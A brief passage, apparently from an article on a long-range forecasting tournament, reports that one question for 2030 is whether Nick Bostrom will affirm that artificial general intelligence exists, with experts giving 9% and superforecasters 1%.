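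More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The answers will test forecasts made eight years ahead, which is still less than half the time from 2025 to 2045.
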